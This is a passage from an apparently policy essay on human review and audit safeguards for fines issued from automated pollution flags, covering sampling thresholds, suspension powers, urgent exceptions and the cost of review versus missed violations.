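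| A penalty goes out on a dismissed flag | Stop all notices until the agency finds the fault |

The limit of eight is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If 1% of penalties are wrongful, a sample of 300 will contain eight or more errors about 1% of the time. If 5% are wrongful, it will do so about 98% of the time. At 3%, the chance is about two in three, so the test cannot reliably separate a tolerable system from a slightly bad one without a larger sample.

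A named official outside the enforcement team has the power to suspend, because the people who run a programme have reasons to wait for more data. During a suspension, the agency still investigates complaints and makes ordinary inspections. It also re-examines earlier penalties that could have the same fault and refunds the wrongful ones without waiting for an appeal. Fines resume only after a new audit sample passes.

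### Too slow, too costly, too lenient

Human review adds little delay to urgent cases, though critics worry that waste will leak into a river in the meantime. The review takes only 20 minutes, and most of the delay comes from the queue, which urgent flags skip. If images show that dumping near a water supply is still going on, the agency can make an exception to its own table, issue a stop order the same day on a reviewer's finding, and hear the owner within three days. It would do so because it judges that the harm from continued dumping is harder to undo than the harm from a mistaken order.

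Review is fairly cheap here. At £40 an hour, the reviews cost £16,000 a month and the audits about £1,300 more, excluding site visits. The 738 correct fines would raise £369,000 if everyone paid. Safeguards can cost much more elsewhere. Maryland's legislative analysts reported that wider limits on paying camera contractors per ticket could cost Montgomery County at least $1.8 million. A benefits agency, which raises no money from fines, would have to weigh the cost against the overpayments it prevents and the harm it avoids.

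Critics are right that the policy lets violations pass. Of the 1,140 violations the model flags each month, 320 lapse and reviewers dismiss another 82, so 35% lead to no penalty. Enforcement can reduce crashes. The Maryland analysts cite a review of 28 studies in which crashes near speed cameras fell by 8% to 49%.

The remedy is to hire more reviewers. Checking the remaining 800 flags would take 267 more hours a month and cost about £10,700. It would find 288 more violations, at a cost of about £37 each, and add about 10 wrongful fines. Issuing fines automatically for those flags would also catch the 32 violations that reviewers would miss, but it would fine 470 more innocent owners.
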